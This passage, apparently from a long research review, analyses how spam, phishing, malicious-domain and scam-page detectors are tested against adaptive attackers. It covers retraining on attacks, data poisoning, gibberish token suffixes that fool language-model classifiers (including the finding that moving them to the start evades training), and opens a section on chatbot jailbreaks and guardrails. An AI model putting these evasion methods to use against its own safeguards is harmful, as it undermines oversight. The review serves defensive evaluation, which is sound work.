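Finding an equilibrium of such a general game is too complex in practice, according to a later paper also called *Adversarial classification* (2018). Dalvi and colleagues instead worked out the first two moves. They computed the spammer's best alterations against an ordinary filter, then the best filter against a spammer who makes those alterations. Li and Vorobeychik point out that the spammer never gets to respond to the improved filter, so the analysis stops just before the fresh-attacker test described for the other cases.

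It also assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied spammers who can only send test messages and see which ones get through. These spammers use "good-word attacks", adding words typical of legitimate mail until the filter lets the message through. For filters that check which words are present, finding the smallest change that evades the filter can be computationally infeasible. But Li and Vorobeychik report that when such a filter adds up word weights, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds a change at most twice as large as the smallest.

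### Training on one year and testing on another

A dated archive allows a simple test of whether training on old spam prepares a filter for new spam. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's thesis *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018) does this test with Guenter's spam archive from 2000 to 2016. For legitimate mail, it uses about 19,000 emails from about 150 employees of the energy company Enron.

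Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda trained a separate filter on each year's spam, always with the Enron mail as the legitimate examples, and then tested it on the other years. Each filter was a weighted sum of words and pairs of words, much like the one in Biggio and colleagues' example, plus the hour and weekday when the email arrived. The thesis shows the accuracies only as graphs and describes the following pattern:

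- The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly on spam from after 2001 and then stayed at roughly the same lower level.
- The filters trained on 2005, 2010 and 2015 were all quite accurate on every year.
- A filter trained on a sample from all the years did better than any of the single-year filters.

The filter from 2005 was still accurate on spam sent eleven years later, so the old and new spam must have had much in common. The filter from 2000 may have failed because spam changed after 2001, or because the archive contains much less spam from 2000. The thesis mentions both explanations. Cutting every year's training set to the same size would have helped to tell them apart.

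However, the good results may depend heavily on the legitimate mail, all of which came from Enron and, according to the thesis, was collected in 2000 and 2001. The words that counted most strongly towards "legitimate" in the all-years filter included "dave" and "daren", probably the names of Enron employees. A filter could score well on this test by recognising Enron's mail and treating everything else as spam. Such a filter would block a lot of ordinary mail at any other company, but the test can't detect this because it includes no legitimate mail from other companies. The yearly comparison also doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed.

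Unlike the other filters, the all-years filter was trained on spam from every year in the test, so its result shows how a bigger archive affects detection of the kinds of spam already in it. To test whether older spam helps a filter catch next year's, researchers could train one filter on 2000 to 2009, say, and another on 2009 alone, then compare their results on 2010.

Even a test on the following year's spam is only a held-out test, because the spammers weren't responding to the filter being tested. In 2006 they were trying to get past the filters then in use, and none of them had seen Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's filter from 2005. If that filter had protected millions of accounts, they would have had a reason to look for its weaknesses.

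### New topics and new disguises

Spam can change because spammers have a new product to sell or because they have found a new way past filters. Both changes make an old filter less accurate, but they call for different responses. Retraining on recent mail handles a new product quite well, since the spammer didn't choose the product to beat the filter. A new evasion technique is a reaction to the filter, and spammers will probably develop another in reaction to the next filter.

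In the thesis, the words that counted most strongly towards "spam" in 2000 and 2001 included "Viagra", "free" and "money". By 2015 and 2016 they had been replaced by terms such as "shift_jis", a way of encoding Japanese text, and "ru", the ending of Russian web addresses. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda concludes that spammers were trying to evade filters with new encodings.

That is one possibility, but an ordinary Japanese email might also use Shift JIS, and a Russian address may just belong to a Russian seller. According to the thesis, the encodings may stand out only because the old Enron mail rarely used them. Word weights can't settle the question, because they don't show why a spammer chose a word. Better evidence would be the same advertisement before and after a filter began to block it. Guerra and colleagues (2010), whose work the thesis describes, came closer to this by running spam through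 successive releases of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, to compare changes in the spam with changes in the filter's rules.

### What is wrong with waiting for real spam

Li and Vorobeychik call periodic retraining on new spam a weak solution. Spammers adapt quickly, while the filter's owner first has to get people to label many new emails.

Attackers can also decide what goes into the archive of real spam, which wasn't true of the archives of robots and Go players. Li and Vorobeychik mention two ways of exploiting this. In a "red herring" attack, the attacker puts a meaningless feature into many messages until the filter has learned to rely on it, and then leaves it out. In a "boiling frog" attack, which researchers have studied in systems that detect unusual behaviour, the attacker shifts the training data in steps too small to notice, which add up to a large change in the filter over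 many rounds of retraining.

A filter owner who simulates spammers avoids the delay and controls what enters the archive, but has to guess how spammers behave.

### Retraining until the simulated spammer has nothing new

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, propose an algorithm called RAD, for "retraining with adversarial examples". It can use any method of training a filter and any model of the spammer:

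1. Train a filter on the original labelled mail.
2. For each spam email in the training data, let the simulated spammer produce the version she would send against this filter.
3. Add each version to the training data, labelled as spam, unless it is already there.
4. Train a new filter on the original mail and all the versions collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the spammer produces nothing new.

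In most of the experiments, the simulated spammer wants a low spam score and few changes. If f(x) is the filter's score for message x, with spam above zero, and c(x, x₀) is the cost of turning her original message x₀ into x, she minimises

f(x) + c(x, x₀)

If the altered message would still be blocked, the simulated spammer sends the original. Her search picks a word at random, makes the change that helps most, and moves on to another word. Because the search can get stuck on a mediocre result, the program repeats it from several random starting points. When the algorithm stopped by itself, it usually needed 5 to 20 rounds.

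RAD comes with a proof, which most versions of the archive loop lack. Define the adversarial loss of a filter as its loss on the legitimate emails plus its loss on the spam after the spammer has altered each message as well as she can. When the algorithm stops, every one of those altered messages is already in the training data, because otherwise the spammer would have produced something new. The training loss also includes the original spam and the older disguises, and no email can have a negative loss. Therefore,

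lowest possible adversarial loss ≤ adversarial loss of the final filter ≤ final training loss

Suppose the final filter's training loss is 10, with 3 from legitimate mail, 1 from the original spam, 2 from older disguises and 4 from the spammer's current best disguises. Its adversarial loss counts only the legitimate mail and the current best disguises, so it is 3 + 4 = 7. Both totals leave out a small penalty for large weights, which is the same in each. The owner can therefore use the training loss as an upper limit on the damage this spammer could do.

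That is a stronger result than low archive evasion, because it covers the simulated spammer's best response to the finished filter. But it depends on several conditions:

- The algorithm must have stopped because the spammer had nothing new. This always happens eventually if there are only finitely many possible messages, but an owner who stops after a fixed number of rounds has no guarantee.
- Nothing may leave the archive. Li and colleagues note that the guarantee also fails if the owner gives the added messages less weight in order to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail.
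- The simulated spammer must find the best disguise every time. A real spammer may find a better one.
- The loss is measured on the training emails, so a filter that has memorised those emails could have a low training loss and still do badly on new ones.

Li and colleagues can relax the third condition a little. If the search misses the best disguise with probability q for each of B spam emails, then with probability 1 − p the bound on the number of errors needs an allowance of

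Bq + (√((ln p)² − 8Bq ln p) − ln p) / 2

With 1,000 spam emails, a 1% chance of missing the best disguise for each, and p = 0.05, the allowance is 10 + 9.4, or about 19 emails. In the paper's tests, the chance of a miss fell quickly towards zero as the number of restarts grew. The allowance accounts for a spammer who solves the assumed problem better than the simulation does, but not for one who is solving a different problem.

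### When the real spammer differs from the simulated one

Li and colleagues first compared RAD with an exact method that minimises the adversarial loss directly. The exact method can handle only about 30 words, and on a problem of that size RAD did nearly as well. They then tried RAD with 2,000 words on three kinds of classifier, including a neural network. The ordinary filters did much worse when the spammer faced only a small penalty for changing an email, while the retrained filters did about equally well whatever the penalty. On unaltered mail, the retrained filters were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones and were sometimes better.

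In these tests, the simulated spammer attacked the finished filter, so they were fresh-attacker tests, but the attacker followed the same rules as in training. Li and colleagues also ran tests in which the rules differed. In one, the owner trained the filter assuming that the spammer's cost rises exponentially with the changes, when it actually rose with their square. RAD still stopped the attacks effectively. Li and Vorobeychik report considerable robustness to several such mistakes.

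These mistakes are fairly mild, though, because a spammer who faces different penalties for her edits still edits the same list of words and may well end up with similar messages. Other experiments by Li and Vorobeychik show how much wrong assumptions about these penalties can matter. The usual model penalizes the spammer for each word she changes, regardless of what replaces it. They also let her swap a word, with little penalty, for a similar one that serves her purpose equally well. When she could swap words that differ by up to two letters, the error of ordinary filters rose sharply, and it rose further with three letters and again with four. A simulation that edits a list of words also can't produce a spammer who puts her text into a picture.

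The best evidence on real people comes from an experiment by Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in which volunteers tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The researchers built a statistical model of the volunteers' behaviour. Li and colleagues then used it as the simulated spammer in RAD, and the retrained filter caught significantly more of the messages people had written than an ordinary filter did. The volunteers were also much less effective than the computer-optimised spammer, so tests with optimised attacks may exaggerate the danger from many real spammers.

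But the test used only ten original emails, and the model had learned from the same experiment that supplied the test messages. The retrained filter was tested on held-out messages that the volunteers had written to beat an earlier filter, and nobody asked a new group of people to beat the retrained one.

### Does it help to keep the old attacks?

RAD keeps everything, so its results don't show what the memory contributes. An experiment in Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's thesis addresses this. It divides 30,540 emails, half of them spam, into ten equal sets. A filter trains on the first set. A simulated spammer who knows the filter's weights then alters the spam in the second set, and the filter is tested on that set. The filter retrains and is tested on an altered third set, and so on.

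Each alteration uses up a random amount, between 1 and 3, of the spammer's budget of 10 per email, so she can make between three and ten alterations. She starts with the ones that lower the score most per unit of budget. The experiment ran 500 times, with the false positive rate fixed at 3% or 5%.

When the spammer removed incriminating words, the filters ranked as follows:

- The best filter had trained on the altered emails from all previous rounds. A filter that had trained on both the altered and the unaltered versions was close behind.
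- A filter that had trained on all previous rounds but only on unaltered emails got gradually worse.
- A filter that had trained only on the latest altered set did badly against a spammer with a budget of 10 but better when the budget was 20.
- A filter that had trained only on the latest unaltered set did badly throughout.

So the memory helped, at least against this spammer. The spammer made new attacks on each finished filter but always used the same method, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the filters would do against a new one. All the filters also did worse as the spammer's budget grew.

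The results were different when the spammer added innocent words instead. The three filters trained on earlier mail as well as the latest set did about equally well, including the one trained only on unaltered emails, and the two trained on the latest set alone did badly. The benefit seems to have come from having more training mail. Comparing only a filter trained on all the past attacks with one trained on the latest unaltered set would have wrongly suggested that it came from the attacks.

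### A guarantee for defenders who only learn from the past

These experiments all depend on a particular spammer, but *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves a result that holds for any sequence of attacks. Its model is about security budgets, but it describes any defender who waits for attacks and then responds.

In each round, a company divides a fixed budget among the possible routes into its computer system. An attacker sees the division and picks her routes, and the company then finds out which ones she used. Spending d on a route raises her cost of using it by d / w, where w is larger for routes that are harder to defend. Her profit is the value of what she reaches minus her costs. The company doesn't know what she wants, and it doesn't know that a route exists until she uses it.

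After every attack, the defender multiplies the attacked route's share of the budget and then scales all the shares back to 100%. In a simple version where each attack doubles a route's weight, a route attacked three times has a weight of 8 and a route attacked once has a weight of 2, so they get 80% and 20% of the budget. If the next attack uses the second route, the split becomes 67% and 33%. A defender who responded only to the latest attack would move the whole budget to the second route and leave the first undefended.

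Barth and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the attacker's average profit against this strategy exceeds her average profit against the best fixed division of the budget by at most

B × √(ln n / 2T) + B × (ln n + v) / T

where B is the budget, n is the number of routes, and v is the average of 1/w. With 100 routes and v = 1, this comes to 21% of the budget after 100 rounds, 5% after 1,000 and 1.6% after 10,000. "Best" here means best in hindsight, chosen by someone who already knows every attack that will come. Researchers call the difference regret.

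Barth and colleagues also describe cases in which a defender who only reacts to past attacks does better than one who plans ahead. If only one of 50 equally accessible targets is valuable and the planner doesn't know which, he has to protect all 50 equally, and the attacker's return on her spending is 50 times what it would be against a planner who knew. The reactive defender soon learns which target she wants. By the same reasoning, training a filter on real spam avoids wasting effort on tricks that no spammer uses.

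However, the theorem guarantees very little about the next attack. The reactive defender spends nothing on a route until someone has used it, so the first attack on every route meets no defence. In an extreme case, an attacker uses a new route in each of 1,000 rounds and never pays anything. The best fixed defence in hindsight would have spread the budget over all 1,000 routes, and with w = 1 everywhere she would have paid a thousandth of the budget each round. The regret per round is therefore 0.1% of the budget, far below the limit in the theorem, because even the best fixed defence would have done little to stop her.

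The comparison also uses the same attacks against both defenders. A spammer facing a different filter would have sent different messages, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Barth and colleagues say their result applies when no single attack is catastrophic, since a defender who learns from attacks has to survive them, and when the defender can move resources without penalty. Ordinary spam satisfies the first condition well because one unwanted advertisement does little harm, but a phishing email that steals an administrator's password might not. The defender must also notice the attacks, and spam that no user reports never reaches the archive.

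In the model, money spent protecting one route does nothing to protect another. But a filter that has learned one disguise may also recognise similar ones, an advantage the model leaves out. How well it recognises them has to be measured.

### Language models as spam filters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured it on filters made from language models. The team included Tseng and Gleave from the Go experiments. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers for several tasks, including separating spam from legitimate email. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. On ordinary email, even the smallest was at least 98% accurate.

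All the attacks insert a short string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, into the email. The string is usually gibberish and goes at the end:

- RandomToken tries ten random tokens at a time until something works.
- GCG also uses ten tokens. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly replaces one token, using the model's gradient to find promising replacements.
- BEAST builds up a string of 25 tokens one by one, keeping the seven best versions at each step. It doesn't need the gradient.

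Howe and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified emails that the attack causes the model to misclassify. This includes legitimate emails misclassified as spam, so it isn't quite an evasion rate. They don't hold the false positive rate fixed, although accuracy on unaltered emails usually stayed the same or improved during the training.

The defence repeatedly retrains the model on an archive of messages rather than attackers. In each round, GCG produces 200 new attacked examples against the current model and adds them to a pool. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, of which 200 are attacked and 800 ordinary in the first round, and 800 are attacked and 200 ordinary from the fourth round on. Once the pool holds more than 800 examples, the program favours those that are recent and that the model finds difficult. It ranks them on both counts, and an example's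 chance of selection halves with every 140 places down the combined ranking. This keeps the newest attacks from being crowded out as the archive grows, but it also means RAD's guarantee doesn't apply.

The training worked well against GCG itself. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. GCG computed new strings against the trained model, on emails not used in training, so these results again show protection against new attacks by a familiar method.

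The more interesting tests changed the attack:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Yes, at all sizes |
| GCG | BEAST | Yes, strongly, at all sizes |
| RandomToken | GCG | Partly: success against small models fell from over 95% to under 75%, and large models gained less |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
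| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | Not reliably at any size |

Training on a strong attack protected against a weaker one that works in a similar way, but training on a weak attack gave only modest protection against a strong one. This suggests that a few well-optimised attacks in a spam archive may be more useful for training than many poorly optimised ones.

The last row is the most worrying, because the attacker used the same method and the same number of tokens and only moved them from the end of the email to the beginning. The models had apparently learned to discount strange text only where they expected it. Howe and colleagues ran this test just once for each size because it needs a lot of computation, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a defender who tested only with BEAST would have concluded that the protection extended to new attacks, when it extended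 only to a new way of finding strings for the same place. Including strings in many positions in the archive would be an obvious remedy, but the owner would have to anticipate that attackers might move them.

### Bigger models and the cost of attack

Increasing a model's size did not reliably protect it. Before any training against attacks, GCG succeeded more often against a Pythia spam filter with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Once this training began, larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computation overall because each round took much more. They were also more robust when the attack string moved a short distance. Where large models started out more robust than small ones, they remained so, but the gap didn't grow.

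Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2%, and how fast this grows as the defender trains for longer. For every size of Pythia model on the spam task, the attacker's computation grew more slowly than the defender's. As an invented example, if the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender who trained four times as long would only double the computation an attacker needs. The relationship was worse for the defender when the test used a new attack. But larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of training, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

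For spam, it matters a good deal how the computation is counted. The defender's figure covers all of the training against attacks, which is done once. The attacker's figure covers a single email, because GCG has to find a new string for each message. KataGo's attackers could reuse the same trained program in game after game, but a spammer sending a million different messages would have to run the attack a million times, unless she found one string that worked in all of them. GCG also requires access to the filter's internal workings, which email providers don't usually share.

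## Phishing pages and malicious domain names: tests on attacks left out of training

Howe and colleagues' spam filters resisted a new program for finding gibberish strings, but not a string moved to the start of the email. Whether protection carries over to new attacks evidently depends on which attack the tester leaves out of training. Researchers studying malicious domain names and scam pages have tested this more thoroughly by leaving out many attacks, one at a time.

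### What a phishing detector sees

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy, usually to get a password or money. A phishing message typically leads to a web page, so a detector can examine the page's address, code or appearance, or the text of the page and message. The attacker can change some of these much more easily than others.

| What the detector examines | What the attacker can change cheaply | What she has to keep |
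|---|---|---|
| Address | Where the page is hosted | Almost nothing |
| Page code | How the code produces the page | A page that displays properly |
| Appearance | Small details, faint noise | Whatever persuades the visitor |
| Text | Wording | The request to click, call or pay |

*PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) describes several changes that attackers can easily make to avoid detection. Blocklists such as Google Safe Browsing record a malicious page's address, so attackers move the page to a new one. Attackers also display words as pictures, which look like ordinary text to a visitor but get past programs that read the page's code. Changing what the visitor sees is harder, because a fake virus warning, for example, has to look alarming to work.

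### Leaving out one family at a time

Leave-one-family-out testing repeats the whole training once for each attack family. With three families, A, B and C, the tester trains one detector on A and B and tests it on C, trains another on A and C and tests it on B, and trains a third on B and C and tests it on A.

The held-out evasion rates are hard to interpret without one more detector, trained on all three families. For each family, the tester can then calculate

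extra evasion = evasion rate when left out − evasion rate when included

Suppose a detector trained on attack families A and B misses family C 90% of the time. If adding C to the training data lowers that to 20%, the detector needs training examples of C to stop it, and A and B were a poor substitute. If adding C lowers it only to 88%, the detector misses most of C either way, and leaving C out made little difference.

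The test is easy if the attack left out of training is nearly the same as one used in training, under a different name. Running the left-out attack again on the finished detector, instead of reusing old examples, comes closer to testing against a new attacker, although the attack method is still a known one.

### Domain names that malware makes up

A botnet is a group of infected computers, or bots, controlled by one attacker. If the bots always fetched their instructions from the same address, defenders would block it. Many bots therefore run a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long list of domain names, and try the names one after another. The attacker runs the same algorithm and registers a few of the names. The defender has to block every name on the list, because the bots need only one that works.

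Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, studied classifiers for recognising algorithmically generated domain names. Their classifier reads only the part of a name that someone would have to register, without endings such as ".com". They trained it on names from 84 generators and about 125,000 harmless names from failed lookups on a university network in 2017.

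A domain name is one of the easiest things for an attacker to change. Nobody reads the names that bots look up, so the attacker can replace every character, as long as the new name follows the registration rules (at most 63 letters, digits and hyphens, for example) and isn't already taken.

Drichel and colleagues built 32 attacks, all with full access to the classifier, which represents each character of a domain name as a list of 128 numbers. Five of the attack methods follow the gradient to adjust these numbers until the classifier labels the name harmless. The results rarely correspond to real characters, so a second step rounds them to the nearest valid ones and picks a length for the name. Combining the five methods with six ways of rounding gives 30 attacks. The other two, HotFlip and MaskDGA, swap characters directly. Against an ordinary classifier, 19 of the 32 attacks had evasion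 rates of about 100%.

To harden the classifier, Drichel and colleagues computed new attacks against the current model throughout training. The attacks alternated between real domain names and adjusted numbers that no real name could produce. Alternating worked better on average than using either kind alone.

Of the 14 earlier studies that Drichel and colleagues reviewed, nine tested no unseen attacks on a hardened classifier, and the other five trained on a single attack and tested on one or two others. Drichel and colleagues left each of the five methods, six ways of rounding, and two character-swapping attacks out of training in turn. They then reran every attack on every finished classifier.

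### What leaving out an attack changed

The table gives evasion rates for five of the attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) appears in two versions, which measure the size of a change differently.

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Trained on all attacks | Trained without this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | over 99% | 96% | 99% |
| PGD, first version | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| MaskDGA | 99% | 77% | 92% |
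| PGD, second version | over 99% | 59% | 77% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 25% | 24% |

Leaving HotFlip and the first version of PGD out of training explains little of their success in the last column. Both did nearly as well against a classifier that had trained on them, with a difference of only two or three percentage points. Including the attack in training made a larger difference for MaskDGA (15 points) and the second version of PGD (18 points). The protection carried over completely to Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that works.

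Training on HotFlip did surprisingly little to stop HotFlip, given that Howe and colleagues got GCG's success rate below 5% by training on GCG. This is probably because GCG could only add ten tokens to an email, whereas a domain name can change completely. Drichel and colleagues argue that an attacker with this much freedom and full knowledge of the classifier will eventually produce names that look just like harmless ones, and that a classifier should let such names through. In support of this, they found that the names that got past the hardened classifier resembled harmless ones in length and choice of characters. This is a reasonable defence of the classifier, but malware on an infected network could still use the names it lets through.

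Drichel and colleagues conclude that the classifier detects most left-out attacks sufficiently well. They consider even an evasion rate of 77% sufficient because they have in mind a system that looks at many names from the same computer before raising an alarm. If a bot tries 50 names and 77% evade the classifier, 11 or 12 are still flagged, which is easy to notice. If 99% evade it, an average of 0.5 names are flagged, the same as for a healthy computer with 50 failed lookups at a false positive rate of 1%.

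These figures come from the first of five training runs, and the runs differed a good deal. In the first run, one attack succeeded 80% of the time against the classifier trained on every attack, but only 29% of the time when the training left out the first version of PGD, a different attack. Drichel and colleagues found this drop in only two of the five runs, and they think that training had settled on a poor solution in those two. A difference of a few points in a single run may therefore mean nothing, and a defender has to test each newly trained classifier against the attacks again, even if the training procedure hasn't changed.

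The researchers also tested the classifier on four sets of names that others had generated to fool other classifiers. Hardening it by training on 32 strong attacks reduced the evasion rate of one set from 78% to 48% and of another from 25% to 18%. The other two sets still evaded the classifier 74% and 80% of the time, no less than before. They came from methods quite different from the attacks used in training, whereas in the spam experiments, training on a strong attack had protected against a weaker one of a similar kind.

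The protection did extend to two simple attacks left out of training. Drichel and colleagues studied the names that had fooled the ordinary classifier and found that many contained hyphens or were very long, both of which were rare in the malicious training data. They wrote one attack that inserts hyphens and another that lengthens the name. Hardening cut the evasion rate of the hyphen attack from 99.9% to 40.0% and that of the length attack from 96.0% to 2.4%. The attacks used in training had exploited the same two weaknesses, so the classifier had already learned not to treat hyphens and long names as signs of a harmless domain. The researchers then looked for similar shortcuts in the hardened classifier and found no obvious ones.

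### Generators that appeared later

Because the training data ended in November 2017, Drichel and colleagues could also test the classifiers on 27 generators that appeared afterwards. The hardened classifier detected more names than the ordinary one for 21 of the 27 generators, and the average evasion rate fell from 24.2% to 19.5%.

More than half of that gain comes from one generator, enviserv, whose evasion rate fell from 67% to 0.2%. Without it, the average improvement is 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.7. Another generator, chaes, evaded both classifiers more than 99% of the time.

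The researchers don't state a false positive rate for this comparison, but they fixed it in another one, which used 373 million harmless names from a company's network and the names that 46 generators produced in April 2019. Hardening lowered average evasion from 31.0% to 26.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and from 10.5% to 8.5% at a rate of 1%. Because the rate was fixed, these modest improvements didn't come from flagging more harmless names.

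A classifier can get better at detecting new generators and still let through 99% of HotFlip's names because only HotFlip targets the classifier. Some names from the 27 generators just happened to look harmless to it because of quirks in its training data, such as the lack of hyphens in malicious names. Training on altered names makes a classifier rely less on such quirks, which is how Drichel and colleagues explain the improvement. HotFlip, however, searches the finished classifier for whatever weaknesses are left. Removing half of them would help a lot against generators that run into them by chance, but HotFlip would still need to find only one for each name.

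### Scam pages with a new design

King and colleagues built PP3D, a browser extension for detecting pages that frighten or tempt visitors into doing something unsafe, such as phoning a fake support line, installing fake software or allowing unwanted notifications. It doesn't cover phishing pages that steal passwords. PP3D takes a screenshot, extracts the visible text, and gives both to a small neural network, so moving the page or rewriting its code doesn't change the network's input.

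Scammers usually run campaigns, in which the same or a very similar page appears on many domains. King and colleagues collected 7,012 screenshots from 74 campaigns and picked ten of the campaigns at random. They trained ten detectors, leaving a different one of the ten campaigns out of each detector's training data, and tested each detector on the campaign left out. At a false positive rate of 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the pages.

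But a campaign is a narrower group than an attack family. The collection has 29 campaigns for fake software downloads alone, so a detector trained without one of them can still learn from the other 28. Several of the ten test campaigns were for fake downloads. Leaving every fake download page, or every technical support scam, out of training would have been a harder test.

King and colleagues also found 137 screenshots from ten new campaigns several months later. The detector caught 134 of them (97.8%), again at a false positive rate of 1%. The three it missed included pages with unusual designs. This is good evidence that scam pages don't change very fast, though the sample is small.

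A 1% false positive rate may be too high for a browser. Someone who opens 1,000 unfamiliar pages, one of them a scam, can expect about ten false warnings and one correct one. King and colleagues give the example of a cosmetics shop whose "Spin to Win" offer looked too much like a fake lottery. The extension avoids many such mistakes by treating the 100,000 most popular sites as safe without checking them, so the detection rates don't apply to a scam page on one of those sites.

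### A new campaign and an adapted attacker

These campaigns, like the later spam in Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's tests, were not a response to the detector being tested. An attacker adapting to PP3D would change only what the detector relies on.

King and colleagues simulated part of this. They computed noise that misleads the network's image-processing part, and had a language model distort the extracted text, at five strengths. Evasion rose from zero on unaltered pages to 3.2% at the lowest strength, 43.6% at the fourth and 96.0% at the highest. They then retrained the detector with altered examples from all five strengths, after which evasion never exceeded 1.8%.

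The second result is harder to interpret because King and colleagues don't say whether they computed new noise against the retrained detector. If they reused noise computed against the old one, the test shows only that the detector had learned to handle old attacks. They also don't say whether the training included harmless pages with added noise. If it didn't, the detector could have learned to treat noise itself as the sign of a scam.

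The simulated attacker also had some unrealistic advantages. The researchers changed the text directly, but a real scammer would have to find noise that makes the text-reading software produce those errors. Visitors might also notice the stronger noise. King and colleagues call the fourth level "slightly noticeable" in one place and clearly perceptible in another.

The results on new campaigns and generators look very different from those on attacks computed against the detector:

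| Test | Adapted to the detector? | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scam campaigns left out of training (King and colleagues) | No | 0% to 0.7% |
| Ten scam campaigns from months later (King and colleagues) | No | 2.2% |
| 27 later domain generators (Drichel and colleagues) | No | 19.5% on average |
| Altered scam pages, before retraining (King and colleagues) | Yes | 3.2% to 96.0% |
| Five domain attacks, each left out in turn (Drichel and colleagues) | Yes | 24% to 99% |

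The scam page figures are all at a false positive rate of 1%. The two studies are not directly comparable in other ways, because a screenshot contains far more information than a domain name. But within each study, the attacks that adapted were generally much more successful.

Scam pages are arguably harder to disguise than domain names, because a page has to persuade somebody and so the scammer can't remove everything that gives it away. Hao and colleagues used an image-generating model to alter company logos so that logo-based phishing detectors missed them but people still recognised them. King and colleagues argue that on the pages PP3D covers, a scammer would have to alter many elements at once, which might make visitors suspicious.

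An experiment could settle this. A tester could give scam designers the finished extension, let them redesign their pages until they evaded it, and then show those pages to volunteers. The test would have to measure both whether the pages evade the detector and whether they still fool people, because a scammer gains nothing from a page that no longer fools anyone.

### Language models that write phishing for training

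In the archive loop for spam, each new attack responds to the current filter. Two recent systems use language models to produce phishing messages in repeated rounds, but in both, the messages respond to something other than a filter.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PEEK*, started with 13,800 phishing emails. A language model, Llama 3.1, learns to write similar ones while a second network learns to distinguish the generated emails from real ones. ChatGPT then checks whether each generated email is phishing, and the system keeps those that pass. It then finds unusual emails and uses their topics as prompts for another round. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds.

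About 85% of the emails passed ChatGPT's check, compared with 21% of those from Llama 3.1 without extra training. Most of that improvement came from ordinary training on phishing emails, and the contest with the second network added only about four percentage points. The emails also covered new subjects, such as parcels with a wrong delivery address.

The second network scores emails on how realistic they are, not on whether they evade a phishing detector. So although the collection is more varied than an ordinary archive, it doesn't consist of attacks that beat an earlier defence.

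Chen and colleagues then used the emails to train existing detectors further and attacked the detectors with four general-purpose tools that alter letters or words. None of these tools had been used to produce the emails, so the test used attacks from outside the training loop. The table shows the success rate of one of the tools, DeepWordBug. The third column is for training on two older collections of machine-written phishing instead.

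| Detector | Before extra training | After training on older collections | After training on PEEK emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQ | 36.8% | 74.4% and 67.2% | 18.8% |
| ALBERT | 67.2% | 17.9% and 87.6% | 40.9% |
| RoBERTa | 14.8% | 26.5% and 32.6% | 8.8% |

PEEK did best for two of the three detectors. For ALBERT, one of the older collections seems to have done better, with a success rate of 17.9%, but that detector was only 59% accurate on unaltered emails. Its scores are consistent with flagging every email in a test set that was 59% phishing, and if that is what happened, the 17.9% means little.

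The improvement from PEEK also partly reflects a low starting point. The extra training raised the three detectors' accuracy on unaltered emails from between 32% and 54% to between 88% and 91%. They may have become harder to fool mainly because they had learned the basic task on this kind of email. The tools only make small edits to existing messages, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors would detect a new phishing email written to get past them.

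The other system, by Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025), in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, replaces the detector with a simulated victim. Each attacker is a strategy in plain English, from which a language model writes several social media messages with a link. Another prompt tells the model to play the recipient and rate how likely it is to click, from 1 to 10. If a strategy's average rating is v, its chance of becoming a parent of new strategies is proportional to

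1.4^v

A strategy rated 8 is therefore 1.4² = 1.96 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 6, compared with only 1.33 times using the raw ratings. The formula thus keeps favoring better strategies even when all of them are already good. New strategies come from combining two parents or from adding an idea from one of 250 psychological theories to an existing strategy. The best strategies also survive unchanged.

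In some runs, the victim also learns. The model periodically receives the ten most effective messages and the victim's current knowledge about phishing, then rewrites that knowledge. The victim therefore keeps only a summary of past attacks. The procedure doesn't require it to face old strategies again, so a rewrite could drop a warning about an old trick, just as a spam filter trained only on the latest spammer can lose its defenses against earlier ones.

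Sato and colleagues report that the strategies became more manipulative than those the model wrote without evolution, and that attackers kept refining their methods while the victim struggled to keep up with all of them. But the attackers and the victim were all instances of Llama 3.1, and a message that convinces Llama might not convince a person. The researchers chose social media messages partly because the model's safeguards often block requests to impersonate a bank, so the simulation leaves out one of the most common kinds of phishing.

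The procedure includes no phishing filter and never tests the trained victim against an attacker from outside the simulation. Such a test could be added by freezing the victim's final knowledge and starting a new population of strategies against it, preferably with a different language model writing the messages.

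## Jailbreak guardrails: classifiers trained on a growing pool of attacks on chatbots

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a message written to get an answer anyway, for example by disguising the request or giving it a false context. A guardrail is a separate classifier that checks the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful.

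Like a scammer redesigning a page, a jailbreaker can change the wording freely but has to keep the request intact. If the disguise is so heavy that the chatbot no longer understands the request, the attack fails. Careful researchers therefore count an evasion only if the disguised message still asks for the same thing, and they usually have another language model judge this.

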